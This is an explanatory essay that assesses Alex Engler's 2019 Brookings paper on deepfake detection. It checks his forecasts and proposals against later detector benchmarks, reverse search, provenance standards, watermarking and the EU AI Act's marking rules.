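# Alex Engler's "Fighting deepfakes when detection fails": the argument, the proposals and how they held up

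## The 2019 paper and its proposals

A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that it appears to show real speech or events. A detector is software that judges from the content alone whether media is AI-made. *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails* is a policy paper by Alex Engler about what governments should do about deepfakes once detectors stop working. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published it on 14 November 2019 in a series on the governance of AI. Engler expected detectors to help for a few years and then fail against the best fakes, and he wanted governments to start funding other defences before then.

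Engler was a data scientist who had spent ten years in policy research organisations, government and university teaching before he became a fellow at Brookings, according to the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy's *Welcoming Our New Staff* (2025). He also taught data science at Georgetown University. *Alex Engler*, a profile from his Brookings years by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, says that his subjects included government oversight of AI and that he was particularly worried about how little the public knows of the effects of digital platforms. After Brookings he worked on AI policy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then became Director for Democracy and Technology at the National Security Council. In May 2025 he joined the University of Pennsylvania's new centre on media and democracy as executive director, according to the Annenberg School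 for Communication's *Introducing the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy*.

### Deepfakes in late 2019

Engler noted that convincing deepfakes in 2019 tended to show people without glasses or beards, filmed by a stationary camera. But the technology was improving quickly. Only a year earlier, generators had rendered teeth poorly, and the people in faked videos had not blinked consistently. Forged videos of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Mark Zuckerberg had made national news. The first direct victims were female journalists and actresses, whose faces forgers had put into pornographic videos.

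Deepfakes were also getting easier to make. A second Brookings report in the same series, which came out soon after Engler's and cites him, describes a face-swapping technique that Israeli researchers announced in August 2019. Earlier methods needed long training on the two faces involved. The new one worked on any pair of people without that training, which saved hours or even days, and the researchers released their model to the public.

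The US presidential election was a year away, and technology companies were putting money into deepfake detectors. Google had released a dataset of real and faked videos for researchers to train them on. Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies, were preparing another dataset and a prize competition, and Facebook had announced $10 million for the effort. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, was working on detectors tailored to individual candidates. PBS's *Why deepfake videos are becoming more difficult to detect* describes how his team analysed hundreds of hours of video to model how each major-party candidate's gestures accompanied their speech. A suspect video could then be compared with the candidate's known habits. A technique of this kind had reached 92% accuracy under experimental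 conditions.

### The forecast

Engler thought detection would be a viable way for social media companies to reduce disinformation in 2020. Detection tools would matter because few people would yet know how realistic deepfakes could be, and many fakes would still be amateurish enough for the best detectors to catch. After that, he expected the tools to lose their value. He guessed that "deepfake supremacy", the point at which the best deepfakes are indistinguishable from authentic recordings and automated detection can't catch them, would come within the next decade, if not sooner, meaning by about the end of 2029. He reasoned that a fake can in principle be perfect and that forgers can use a good detector to train better fakes.

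This claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only the best fakes. Engler expected some constraints to remain even for those: a single camera on a single face, no beard, and compressed video.

The prediction is also hard to score. The paper's summary put the end of automated detection in the "relatively near future", which sounds sooner than a decade. Engler gave no error rate at which a detector would count as having failed, and he didn't say what share of the fakes in circulation would have to be undetectable before detection stopped being worth the money. The best deepfakes could well beat every detector while the same detectors still caught most of the fakes people upload. Engler allowed that this might be true of the early 2020s, when he expected plenty of amateur work, but he said little about whether it might also be true later.

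### The harms he expected

Engler granted that one spectacular, well-timed deepfake could temporarily crash the stock market, cause a riot or throw an election, but he didn't think this was likely. He expected many fakes to spread slowly and leave people less sure of what was authentic. Some would come from amateurs with satirical or political aims, and others from influence campaigns run by foreign states or for advertising money. His Brookings colleague's report put more weight on the risk from a single deepfake, warning that a well-timed forgery could tip an election and that a faked order from President Trump to deploy forces against North Korea could set off a nuclear war.

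From the slow flood Engler expected three effects:

- **Disinformation.** People react more viscerally to false images, audio and video than to false text, so the fakes travel faster. Engler adds a suggestion that such material can create memories of events that never happened.
- **Exhaustion of critical thinking.** Working out whether something is true takes more effort, especially when it doesn't come from a trusted outlet. People who are unsure may also hold back from sharing things that are accurate.
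- **The liar's dividend.** This is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The term comes from the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron.

The paper's support for the first two is thin. It gives no source for the claim about speed, and its only source for the claim about false memories is a news article. There was already something close to a real case of the liar's dividend. Opponents of Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, asserted that a video meant to show his good health was a deepfake, and later cited it as part of the justification for an attempted coup. Outside experts could not determine whether the video was authentic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023).

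Engler expected all three harms to be at their worst in the immediate future, while deepfake quality rose and public awareness lagged. This is doubtful for the liar's dividend. Chesney and Citron suggested it could grow stronger as more people learn what the technology can do, since falsely calling a real recording a deepfake only works on an audience that knows deepfakes exist. If they are right, public education helps with the first harm but may worsen the third. The timing also weakens Engler's own argument a little, because it places the worst of the harm in the years when he thought detectors would still work.

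### What he recommended

The Brookings paper makes three formal recommendations to policymakers:

1. Keep funding detection through the Media Forensics programme (MediFor) of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and add grants for collaboration between detection projects and for training journalists and fact-checkers to use the tools.
2. Create a separate stream of funding for new tools that might still work when deepfakes are undetectable, such as reverse video search or blockchain-based verification.
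3. Encourage the release of large social media datasets, so that social scientists can study how disinformation spreads and test ways of countering it.

Engler proposed that the government support an intermediary to distribute deepfake detectors securely and teach people to use them, which he judged would add as much value as additional detection models. Forgers could train against any published detector, so he wanted researchers to stop simply releasing new ones as open-source software. But researchers were not necessarily equipped to decide which newspapers and nonprofits to trust with them, and journalists might not be able to use the models well without training.

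Engler supported some of the new tools more than others. He argued fairly strongly for reverse video search, because most deepfakes so far had been built on publicly available footage that a search could find. He included blockchain verification, in which a creator registers content on an unalterable ledger, in his formal recommendation, but in the body of the paper he called it only "worth keeping an eye on". He thought news agencies might adopt it, but that it would probably never reach most content made by ordinary people.

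Engler discussed the law last and made no formal recommendation about it. He called legal remedies "limited in their influence" but thought they had a role. He covered proposals to qualify Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and California's then-new ban on deepfakes of politicians within 60 days of an election. He also covered existing law, such as copyright and the right of publicity, which mostly depends on finding the person who made the fake.

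Several of the companies with the most at stake in these questions gave Brookings money. The paper discloses that Microsoft supported the Brookings initiative that produced it, and that Amazon, Facebook and Google gave the institution general, unrestricted support. Brookings states that no donation influenced the findings. The text gives no reason to doubt this, and Engler treats the case for more platform liability fairly. Still, none of his three formal recommendations would put a binding duty on a platform. In two of them he asks for public money, and in the third he asks policymakers to "encourage" companies to share data.

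### What became of the DARPA programme

MediFor began in 2016. DARPA's *Media Forensics* describes its purpose as automatically assessing the integrity of images and videos and explaining how someone had manipulated them. Engler wanted its funding expanded, as proposed in a defence bill that the House of Representatives had passed. He also approved of a $5 million competition for new detection tools planned at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA.

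MediFor ended in the 2021 fiscal year, but the government kept funding detection. DARPA had started a successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), in 2020. For fiscal 2024 it requested $18 million for SemaFor, $4 million less than the previous year's appropriation. Congress also passed a law directing the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated content, and NIST, the federal standards institute, to support work on measurements and standards for examining it.

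SemaFor's reasoning has something in common with Engler's. DARPA's *SemaFor* says that detectors relying on statistical fingerprints can often be fooled with modest extra resources. DARPA's fiscal 2025 budget document, quoted in Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, goes further and calls purely statistical methods "now insufficient". But DARPA responded by building a different kind of detector, which looked for errors of meaning, such as a face with mismatched earrings. DARPA hoped that forgers would have to get every such detail right, because a defender would need to find only one mistake.

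DARPA ended SemaFor in September 2024. In March 2025, it handed the programme's open research competition to the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes (DARPA, *Furthering deepfake defenses*, 2025). It also hired Aptima, which had led SemaFor's testing, to bring the tools to market. So Engler got roughly the continued funding he asked for. But DARPA did nearly the opposite of what he advised on distribution, putting many of the tools in an open-source repository for anyone to use and develop.

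### Contemporaries who doubted technical fixes

Two months before Engler's paper, Paris and Donovan (2019) argued in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that deepfakes are not a new threat to democracy. They coined the term "cheap fake" for manipulation that needs no machine learning, and traced decades of it. The crudely altered video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that Facebook refused to take down in 2019 fits the description. Some of their examples involve unaltered footage, which even a perfect deepfake detector would not flag. They wrote that television coverage of the Gulf War, for instance, used real images to suggest an even fight and left out how lopsided the deaths were.

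Paris and Donovan's objection to technical fixes was mainly about power. Paris told Schiffer (2019), in *AI can't protect us from deepfakes, argues new report*, that panic over deepfakes justifies quick solutions that leave structural inequality alone, and that new technical systems could give companies an opportunity to build a repository of people's online lives. Chesney wasn't convinced that it is inherently bad for companies to hold more information, but he and Paris agreed that some technical fix was necessary and had to work alongside the law. Engler cites Paris and Donovan for the point that altered media long predate deepfakes, but he doesn't take up their argument about power and objects instead that detectors would stop working.

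Many technical people shared some form of that complaint. An earlier Brookings article, *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and the uncertain future of truth*, had said that detection would never be perfect and would often lag behind the best fakes. It also raised the question of what people should believe when two detectors disagree. Farid said that people working on video synthesis outnumbered those working on detection by 100 to 1. (By October 2026, he estimated that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*.) Hao Li, who worked on the detection technique that had reached 92% accuracy, spoke of an arms race. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati was as pessimistic as Engler. Eleven days after Engler's paper came out, The New York Times quoted him as saying that detection would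 be reasonably effective in the short term, but that telling real pictures from fake ones would be impossible in the longer run.

The prediction was not unusual in late 2019. Engler was more distinctive in asking what to fund before detection failed. He proposed paying for detectors immediately, keeping them out of forgers' hands, and using the remaining years to develop tools that don't depend on spotting the fake. His Brookings colleague, who was similarly pessimistic, proposed a nonpartisan "SWAT team" of researchers who would judge suspect videos for candidates within 24 hours during the 2020 campaign. That plan needed experts who could still tell a deepfake from a real recording, while Engler was planning for the time when they couldn't.

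## Why he expected detection to fail, and what detectors can do now

The Brookings paper gives four reasons to expect detectors to fail. Forgers remove the telltale signs that detectors rely on, they can use a detector to train better fakes, a fake can in principle be perfect, and even a detector that catches 90% of fakes lets too many through. Keeping detectors secret helps if forgers train against published ones, but makes no difference if fakes become perfect.

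### Forgers fix the telltale signs

In 2018, researchers at the University at Albany noticed that people in deepfake videos blinked irregularly, and they built a detector that looked for this. Within a few months, new deepfakes no longer had the flaw. Engler expected the other flaws researchers had described to disappear too, such as distorted facial features, lighting that changes between frames, and mouth movements that don't match the speech. He also thought that research on detection inadvertently showed forgers what to improve.

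Forgers can easily fix blinking, though, because anyone can see it. Most modern detectors learn from examples and pick up faint patterns that nobody has named, and some of these patterns also appear in later fakes. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025), Yermakov, Cech and colleagues trained a detector called GenD on a 2019 collection of 720 real videos and four sets of fakes made from them. They then tested it on 14 other collections of face deepfakes, released between 2019 and 2025. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GenD averaged about 0.91. It did worse on the two collections from 2025, where its versions scored between 0.78 and 0.90, but its training was still useful after six years of new forgery methods.

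This is less reassuring than it looks, because the collections may be too easy. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (Pagon, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models that had not been trained to spot fakes, leaving them unchanged and adding only a simple linear classifier. On one of the 2025 collections in GenD's test, this approach reached an AUC of 0.797, against 0.830 for the best specialised detector in the comparison. On a large benchmark of AI-generated video, the figures were 0.885 and 0.898. If a generic model can nearly match specialised detectors, a high score is weak evidence that a detector has learned to recognise forgery.

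### Forgers can train against a detector

Engler's next argument comes from the way a generative adversarial network (GAN) works. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One, the generator, makes fakes, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real examples. Training goes as follows:

1. The generator turns random numbers into a batch of images, which at first look like noise.
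2. The discriminator receives these images mixed with real ones and estimates how likely each is to be real.
3. The training program compares the estimates with the right answers and adjusts the discriminator so that it makes fewer mistakes.
4. The program then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator would rate its images as more likely to be real.
5. The cycle repeats until the generator can usually fool the discriminator.

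A deepfake detector does the same job as the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. Engler argued that the two are therefore interchangeable, and that anyone with a copy of a detector could use it to produce fakes "specialized in being convincing to that detector". Because AI researchers routinely publish their code and models, he proposed sharing detectors through an intermediary rather than releasing them openly.

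One problem with this argument is that fakes trained against one detector are tuned to fool that detector, and one that relies on different evidence may still catch them. Another is that GANs are no longer central. Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, now dominate high-quality image generation from text, according to Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues in *VendorBench-100* (2026). Standard diffusion training has no discriminator for a detector to replace, although forgers may find other ways to evade a detector they know.

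Withholding a detector may also achieve little if others can easily build one that is about as good. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), three graduate students, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, retrained publicly available vision models on images from social media. In earlier tests on the collection they used, this approach had been 63% accurate and the best commercial tool 82%. With better training settings, the students reached 81%. Their model may have had an advantage over the commercial tool because it had trained on other images from the same collection, and calling every image fake would have scored 61%. Still, the gap between secret and public detectors was much smaller than the earlier tests had suggested.

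### A fake can be perfect

Engler thought it was too optimistic to compare deepfake detection to cybersecurity, as people often do. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders keep trading the advantage because new computer systems keep introducing new weaknesses. A deepfake, however, can become indistinguishable from an authentic recording. He expected the best fakes to lead to a "cat-and-cat game" in which automated detection could do nothing.

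A mathematical bound makes this precise. Computer scientists published it for AI-written text, but it holds for any two distributions, so it applies equally to real and generated video. It uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how far two distributions differ. TV is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For any detector:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Any detector flags some set of possible videos. TV is the largest gap, across all such sets, between the share of generated videos and the share of real videos that fall in the set. The share of generated videos that a detector catches can therefore exceed its false-positive rate, the share of real videos it wrongly calls fake, by at most TV. Adding up this limit over all false-positive rates gives the bound.

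If TV is 0.5, the best possible detector has an AUC of at most 0.875. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.595, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of fakes. If TV is zero, no detector can do better than chance. So Engler was right that perfect fakes would be impossible to detect. But the bound doesn't show that generators will ever produce them. He expected them to because of the pace of progress since the invention of GANs in 2014, and the money, data and computing power going into AI. Fooling a human viewer is also much easier than bringing TV close to zero.

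Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one item to judge, such as many posts from a Twitter account that might be a bot. One post may give almost no evidence, but small differences add up, and the total variation distance (TV) between two collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples needed grows with (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC)), where TV is the distance for a single sample and AUC is the target score. Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. The simplest version of the result assumes independent samples from the same source, but they also extend it to samples that depend on one another.

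This answer works well for nearly perfect fakes, but not at all if TV is exactly zero. It also requires someone to know which items belong together, and an account can mix real videos with fake ones. It offers little protection against a single fake released at the right moment, but Engler expected most of the harm to come from large numbers of fakes, where it works best.

### Catching 90% is too little

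Engler's remaining argument is about scale. Catching 90% of deepfakes may sound excellent, he wrote, but bots and trolls can mass-produce fakes and distribute them widely, so the ones that get through still matter. He didn't discuss authentic items that a detector wrongly flags, and on a large platform these may be the bigger problem. Suppose that users upload 1,000,000 videos, 1% of them fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes with a false-positive rate of 5%:

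- Of the 10,000 fakes, it catches 9,000 and misses 1,000.
- Of the 990,000 real videos, it wrongly flags 49,500.

Only about 15% of the flagged videos are fake. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would produce 9,900 false alarms, more than the number of fakes caught. A platform could hardly delete videos just because a detector flagged them, but it could send them to human reviewers.

But mass production also helps the detector, for the reason Chakraborty and colleagues give. Suppose an account posts ten videos and the platform acts only if the same detector flags at least three. If the detector's errors are independent, the platform would catch almost every account that posts only fakes, and would wrongly act against about 1.2% of honest accounts. That independence is doubtful, because a detector that can't recognise a particular generator's output may miss all ten fakes, and tests from 2026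 suggest that such failures are common.

### Detectors on realistic video

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tried to reproduce the conditions in which people encounter fake video. They assembled 10,000 clips, about 70% of them generated or edited with AI, on subjects including crime, disasters and war. Some of the real footage had camera flaws, such as unsteady autofocus, that can look like AI artefacts. They then simulated reposting every clip one to 20 times, with compression settings modelled on WhatsApp, TikTok, X and other platforms.

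At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best of the 18 detectors, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes. Among the million uploads in the example above, it would catch about 1,400 fakes and raise about 9,900 false alarms. GenD had an AUC of just 0.570, though its makers designed it for faces and many of these clips show whole scenes.

Liu and colleagues also separated the effect of new generators and subjects from the effect of reposting. They ran some of the detectors on an earlier public benchmark, on their own clips before compression, and on the same clips after repeated compression. These are the AUCs:

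| Detector | Earlier benchmark | New clips, before reposting | New clips, after reposting |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.98 | 0.93 | about 0.52 |
| Skyra-RL | 0.74 | 0.63 | about 0.57 |
| D3 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 |

WaveRep looks for faint, fine-grained patterns that compression removes, and its performance fell almost to chance within five repostings. Skyra-RL, built on a model that handles both images and language, lost more performance from the new generators and subjects than from compression. D3 looks at how a video changes from frame to frame. Reposting barely affected it, but it was never strong, catching only 1.3% of fakes at a false-positive rate of 1%. At its normal setting, its false-positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on real videos with camera flaws than on ordinary real ones.

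A second test, designed differently, had similar results. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other newsworthy events. They gave nine video generators the first frame of each clip and a description of what happened, which produced 16,056 fakes for a benchmark called RA-Bench. Seven conventional detectors had scored AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on public benchmarks, but their average AUC on RA-Bench was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. The best general-purpose AI model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro (since superseded), reached about 63% accuracy with real and fake videos weighted equally.

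Skyra initially did better, with about 69% accuracy, but it relied partly on timestamps. It labeled a clip fake far more often if the clip ended at exactly five seconds, probably because of a quirk in its training data. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers without changing the images, its accuracy fell to about 55%.

They also simulated reposting for 150 of the events. Skyra and another detector of its type, in five configurations, caught an average of 46.0% of the original fakes. When the fakes were compressed, shrunk, reduced to a lower frame rate and given a news badge, the detectors caught 1.4%. Adding just the badge to compressed fakes reduced the share caught from 29.9% to 14.0%, although it changed nothing in the scene.

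### People are not much better

Twenty reviewers also judged the RA-Bench videos. They recognised generated videos 60.3% of the time and mistook real videos for generated ones 22.8% of the time. They recognised only 40.7% of the videos from Seedance 2.0, compared with 75.8% from the generator whose videos were easiest to recognise.

Three reviewers watched each fake, and two more checked the ones that all three had called real. All five called 633 of the fakes real. If reviewers had called fakes real at random, at their average rate, only about 70 would have passed all five, so most of the 633 probably passed because they were convincing. Gemini's accuracy on these fakes and the matching real clips was about 55%, slightly better than chance.

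In the smaller human test by Liu and colleagues, 212 students and 13 AI specialists judged 22 clips. They were correct about 55% of the time, which they could have matched by calling every clip fake. The specialists did no better than the students.

### Where detectors do better

Some commercial tools do much better, at least on still images. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 detectors on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real, which they had chosen to be difficult. Neural Defend had an AUC of 0.979 and caught 98.7% of the fakes, and Reality Defender had an AUC of 0.890 and caught 83.5%. GenD had an AUC of only 0.597. But Neural Defend wrongly flagged three of the real images and Reality Defender flagged two, and 21 real images are too few to tell whether a tool could work at a false-positive rate of 1%.

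The other three commercial tools flagged none of the real images as fake, but caught only 25–35% of the fakes. Two of them, TruthScan and Hive, still separated real from fake fairly well, with AUCs of at least 0.90. They missed so many fakes largely because of where their default cut-offs were set.

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen tools in early 2026. Many of the tools quickly recognised a simple ChatGPT image of two people laughing but struggled with an invented seaside port. They were generally better at recognising real images than fake ones, and most missed AI edits to real photographs, including an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted. They did well on fake audio, even when it had been heavily altered.

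The finding about real images doesn't hold for every tool. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) ran 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war through five detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources (*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). The detectors wrongly labelled a photograph AI-generated in 13.33% of the tests. ScamAI was wrong about six of the 15, while Hive and Sightengine made no such mistakes. But Sightengine recognised only five of 15 photographs that the testers had altered heavily with AI. AI or Not recognised all 15, though it wrongly flagged one real photograph. The sample is small, but social media users have already cited a false alarm, a Hive score of 96.9%, as proof that a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu was fake.

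### Right, but for a different reason

Engler was right that the detectors anyone can download would fall behind, at least on reposted video from new generators. The evidence doesn't support the explanation he stressed most, that forgers would train against detectors. Neither of the large video tests examined whether they had. Their reports attribute the failures to unfamiliar generators and subjects, and to compression. Siwei Lyu, one of the researchers behind the blinking detector, gives much the same explanation in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article "Do AI Detection Tools Work?" (2025), saying that detectors go out of date if their training data didn't include new types of fakes. This is closest to Engler's point about telltale signs, except that a new generator may leave different traces without anyone fixing the old ones on purpose.

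The tests also don't show that fakes have become perfect. Under the bound on AUC, a high score is possible only if real and fake videos differ. WaveRep's 0.93 before reposting implies a TV of at least 0.63 between the real and fake clips in that collection, although some of the difference may come from how the researchers put the collection together. Compressing both kinds of video in the same way can only bring them closer, so reposting makes detection harder even if generators don't improve. D3 still scored about 0.69 after reposting, so some difference remains. Liu and colleagues suggest training detectors on reposted video and combining several kinds of evidence, but they haven't shown how much this would help. They agree with Engler that a generator whose output fully matched real video would leave nothing to detect.

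This weakens the case for restricting the release of detectors. Secrecy can protect a detector from forgers who would train against it, but it doesn't help the detector handle new generators or compression. It also makes faults harder for outsiders to find. Liang and colleagues could discover Skyra's reliance on timestamps because they had the model and information about its training data, and Liu and colleagues tested only detectors with published code. An intermediary of the kind Engler proposed would need to give access to independent testers as well as newsrooms.

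## Checking media without a detector: reverse search and provenance

Detection tests whether a clip looks fake. A journalist can also use reverse search to find where the footage has appeared before, or check its provenance, a verifiable record of who made it, how they made it and any later changes. Neither method relies on flaws in the fake, so both can work on one that no detector would recognise.

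### Searching for the original

Reverse image search lets a user upload a photo and uses computer vision to find similar ones online. An older copy may show that someone altered the photo or took it out of context, as happened with many pictures that circulated during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In the Brookings paper, Engler pointed out that the public had no such tool for video in 2019. He wanted the government to pay for one and release it, either through DARPA's existing programme or through the AI research institutes that the National Science Foundation was about to fund.

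A video is a series of images, so in principle the same method can work frame by frame. Software would take stills from the clip, search for each one, and check whether several matches come from one older video in the same order. It would have to look for similar frames rather than identical ones, because reposting slightly changes the pixels. It would also have to process many images, since one minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 stills. Anyone can do a crude version manually by running a few screenshots through an image search.

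Suppose a forger takes a broadcaster's published video of a politician's speech and swaps in another politician's face. The background, the camera angle and the other people still match, so a reverse search can find the original, and comparing the two shows what changed. This works however convincing the face swap is. But the search fails if the forger filmed the scene privately, or if the original isn't in the search index.

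Reverse search is also good at exposing old footage with a false caption, which a detector can't help with because the footage is real. If a video supposedly shows last night's bombing, finding a copy from three years ago shows that the caption is false.

A clip generated from a text description has no original, so a reverse search returns nothing, just as it would for a genuine video that a bystander uploaded a minute ago. But Liang and colleagues made their fake crisis videos from the first frame of real ones, so a search for that frame might lead to the real event, even though the rest of the clip is invented.

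Engler's premise that most deepfakes reuse public footage is weaker now that generators can work from text. The case for a public search tool probably depends more on finding recycled real footage, a use he mentioned only in passing, than on finding deepfakes.

### Registering originals on a blockchain

Reverse search starts from a suspect clip and works backwards. Registration starts with the original. Engler gave it only a few sentences. A typical scheme works as follows:

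1. The creator's software runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, while changing a single pixel gives a completely different one.
2. The software adds the fingerprint and the time to a ledger, copies of which sit on many computers. Each new block of entries contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so changing an old entry would break the chain after it.
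3. Later, someone who wants to check a copy of the file calculates its fingerprint.
4. They look for that fingerprint in the ledger. If it is there, this exact file existed by the recorded time.

Registering a file doesn't prove that it is genuine. A forger can register a deepfake a second after making it, or register somebody else's video before its owner does. A failed match doesn't prove that a file is fake either, because a platform that compresses an upload changes its fingerprint. The creator therefore has to keep the original file and produce it in a dispute. Engler likewise saw registration as useful for people with a significant stake in proving that their version came first. A news agency, for example, could show that its recording of a speech existed hours before an altered one appeared.

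Engler doubts that registration would reach ordinary people's content, and he seems to be right. People would have to sign up for a service and use it before they knew which of their videos anyone would dispute.

Sam Gregory, executive director of the human rights organisation WITNESS, raised another objection, to permanence itself, in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Gregory, 2023). He argued that people need to be able to edit and redact sensitive footage, and that some, such as survivors of domestic violence, need to stay anonymous. A ledger that stores only fingerprints needn't reveal anyone's identity, but blurring one face produces a new file that no longer matches the original entry.

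### Content Credentials and watermarks

The main systems that companies built attach the record to the media instead. Content Credentials follow the standard of an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). They bind signed metadata, or data about the file, to the file. The metadata can describe how the content was captured or generated and what edits followed. The signer uses a secret key to create the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if someone changes the signed data without the secret key. Some cameras can sign a recording as they make it, so real footage can carry a record too.

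A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output so that software can recognise the output later. Google DeepMind's SynthID works on images, audio and video. Google says its partners on the technology include Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Because a watermark is part of the picture or sound, it can survive when the attached metadata is gone.

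Gregory complained that people use "watermarking" for both of these and for visible labels, although the three fail in different ways. Visible labels are easy to crop out or mask. He expected an effective system to combine signed metadata with some form of watermark. WITNESS is a member of the C2PA, so he was partly recommending a standard his own organisation had helped write, though he also spent much of his testimony on its dangers.

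### One video, from generator to viewer

Someone generating a video of a burning oil refinery could avoid both a Content Credential and a watermark by choosing a tool that adds neither, such as an older model from before its maker began marking its output.

Next they edit the clip. Recording it off a screen creates a new file without the signed metadata. The watermark may survive, but not reliably. A review of the available tools by the EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, describes SynthID's checker failing on a photograph of a Google AI image on a screen. It also cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's checker failed to identify some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the checker was a preview and that its watermark should survive common edits but may be lost under heavy cropping. Some people have also built tools that they claim remove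 SynthID.

When someone uploads a video, the platform may strip its metadata, and heavy compression can make its watermark hard to read. The C2PA standard allows for reconnecting content to a provenance record that has been stripped, but someone has to look for the record. Even if the metadata and watermark both survive, most viewers will learn nothing from them unless the platform reads them and shows a label.

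A suspicious viewer can download the video and check it. Google first offered its checker to journalists and other early testers in 2025, then put it into Gemini, Chrome and Search in late 2025 and 2026. Other companies followed in 2026:

| Company | What its checker looks for | Media | Whose AI content it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID; Gemini also reads Content Credentials | Images, audio, video | Google's |
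| OpenAI | SynthID and C2PA metadata | Images, audio | OpenAI's |
| Meta | Its own watermark, Content Seal | Images, audio, video | Meta's |
| TikTok | Invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata | Images, video | ByteDance's, including TikTok and CapCut |

The viewer usually doesn't know which company's tool made the video, so they may have to try several checkers. If the video came from OpenAI, the company's own checker won't accept it, although journalists have tried submitting screenshots. The file can also be too large, since Meta limits videos to 50 MB and Google and TikTok limit them to 100 MB. Gregory warned in 2023 that ordinary people couldn't be expected to run a series of tools to find out which brand of watermark a video might contain, but that is roughly what they now have to do.

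### What a missing mark means

A clip with no mark may be a real recording, a fake from a tool that doesn't add marks, or a fake that lost its mark. If 100 of 200 circulating videos of an event are AI-made, and 60 of those still have a readable mark, then 40 of the 140 unmarked videos, or about 29%, are fake. If only 20 of the fakes still have a readable mark, 80 of the 180 unmarked videos are fake, or about 44%. In both cases a missing mark lowers the chance that a video is fake from the initial 50%, but it is far from proof that the video is real. It is even weaker evidence against a deliberate forgery, because a competent forger will avoid marks or try to remove them.

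Finding a watermark is much better evidence than not finding one, but it shows only that an AI tool was involved. Google's tools also add SynthID to content they alter, so a real photograph with an AI edit may contain the same watermark as an AI-generated one. This could add to the liar's dividend, because someone who wanted to discredit a genuine video could run it through an AI editor and then point to the watermark.

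Content Credentials on real recordings have the opposite problem, because people may take them as proof that the footage is truthful. A state-run television channel could sign all its footage and still mislead viewers. A citizen journalist might not have a camera that signs footage, or might leave the feature off for safety. Gregory feared that audiences would trust the channel and doubt the journalist, and he argued that provenance for media made without AI should always be optional.

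### Marking becomes a legal duty

On 30 July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues objected that Content Credentials and SynthID depend on voluntary adoption. Three days later, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act began requiring companies that provide new generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the deadline for generators already on the market to 2 December 2026. Companies that miss it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

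The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) sets out a separate duty for people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes or to write text published on matters of public interest. Since 2 August, they have had to label this content clearly. The EU therefore doesn't require a visible label on everything made with AI, though news reports sometimes imply it does. The law also leaves a lot of older content unmarked. According to the law firm Cobalt (2026), material in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, though the Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

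A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. It asks for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and the image-generator company Black Forest Labs, according to the European Commission (2026). This suggests that more files will start out with a mark, but it doesn't show how many marks survive an upload.

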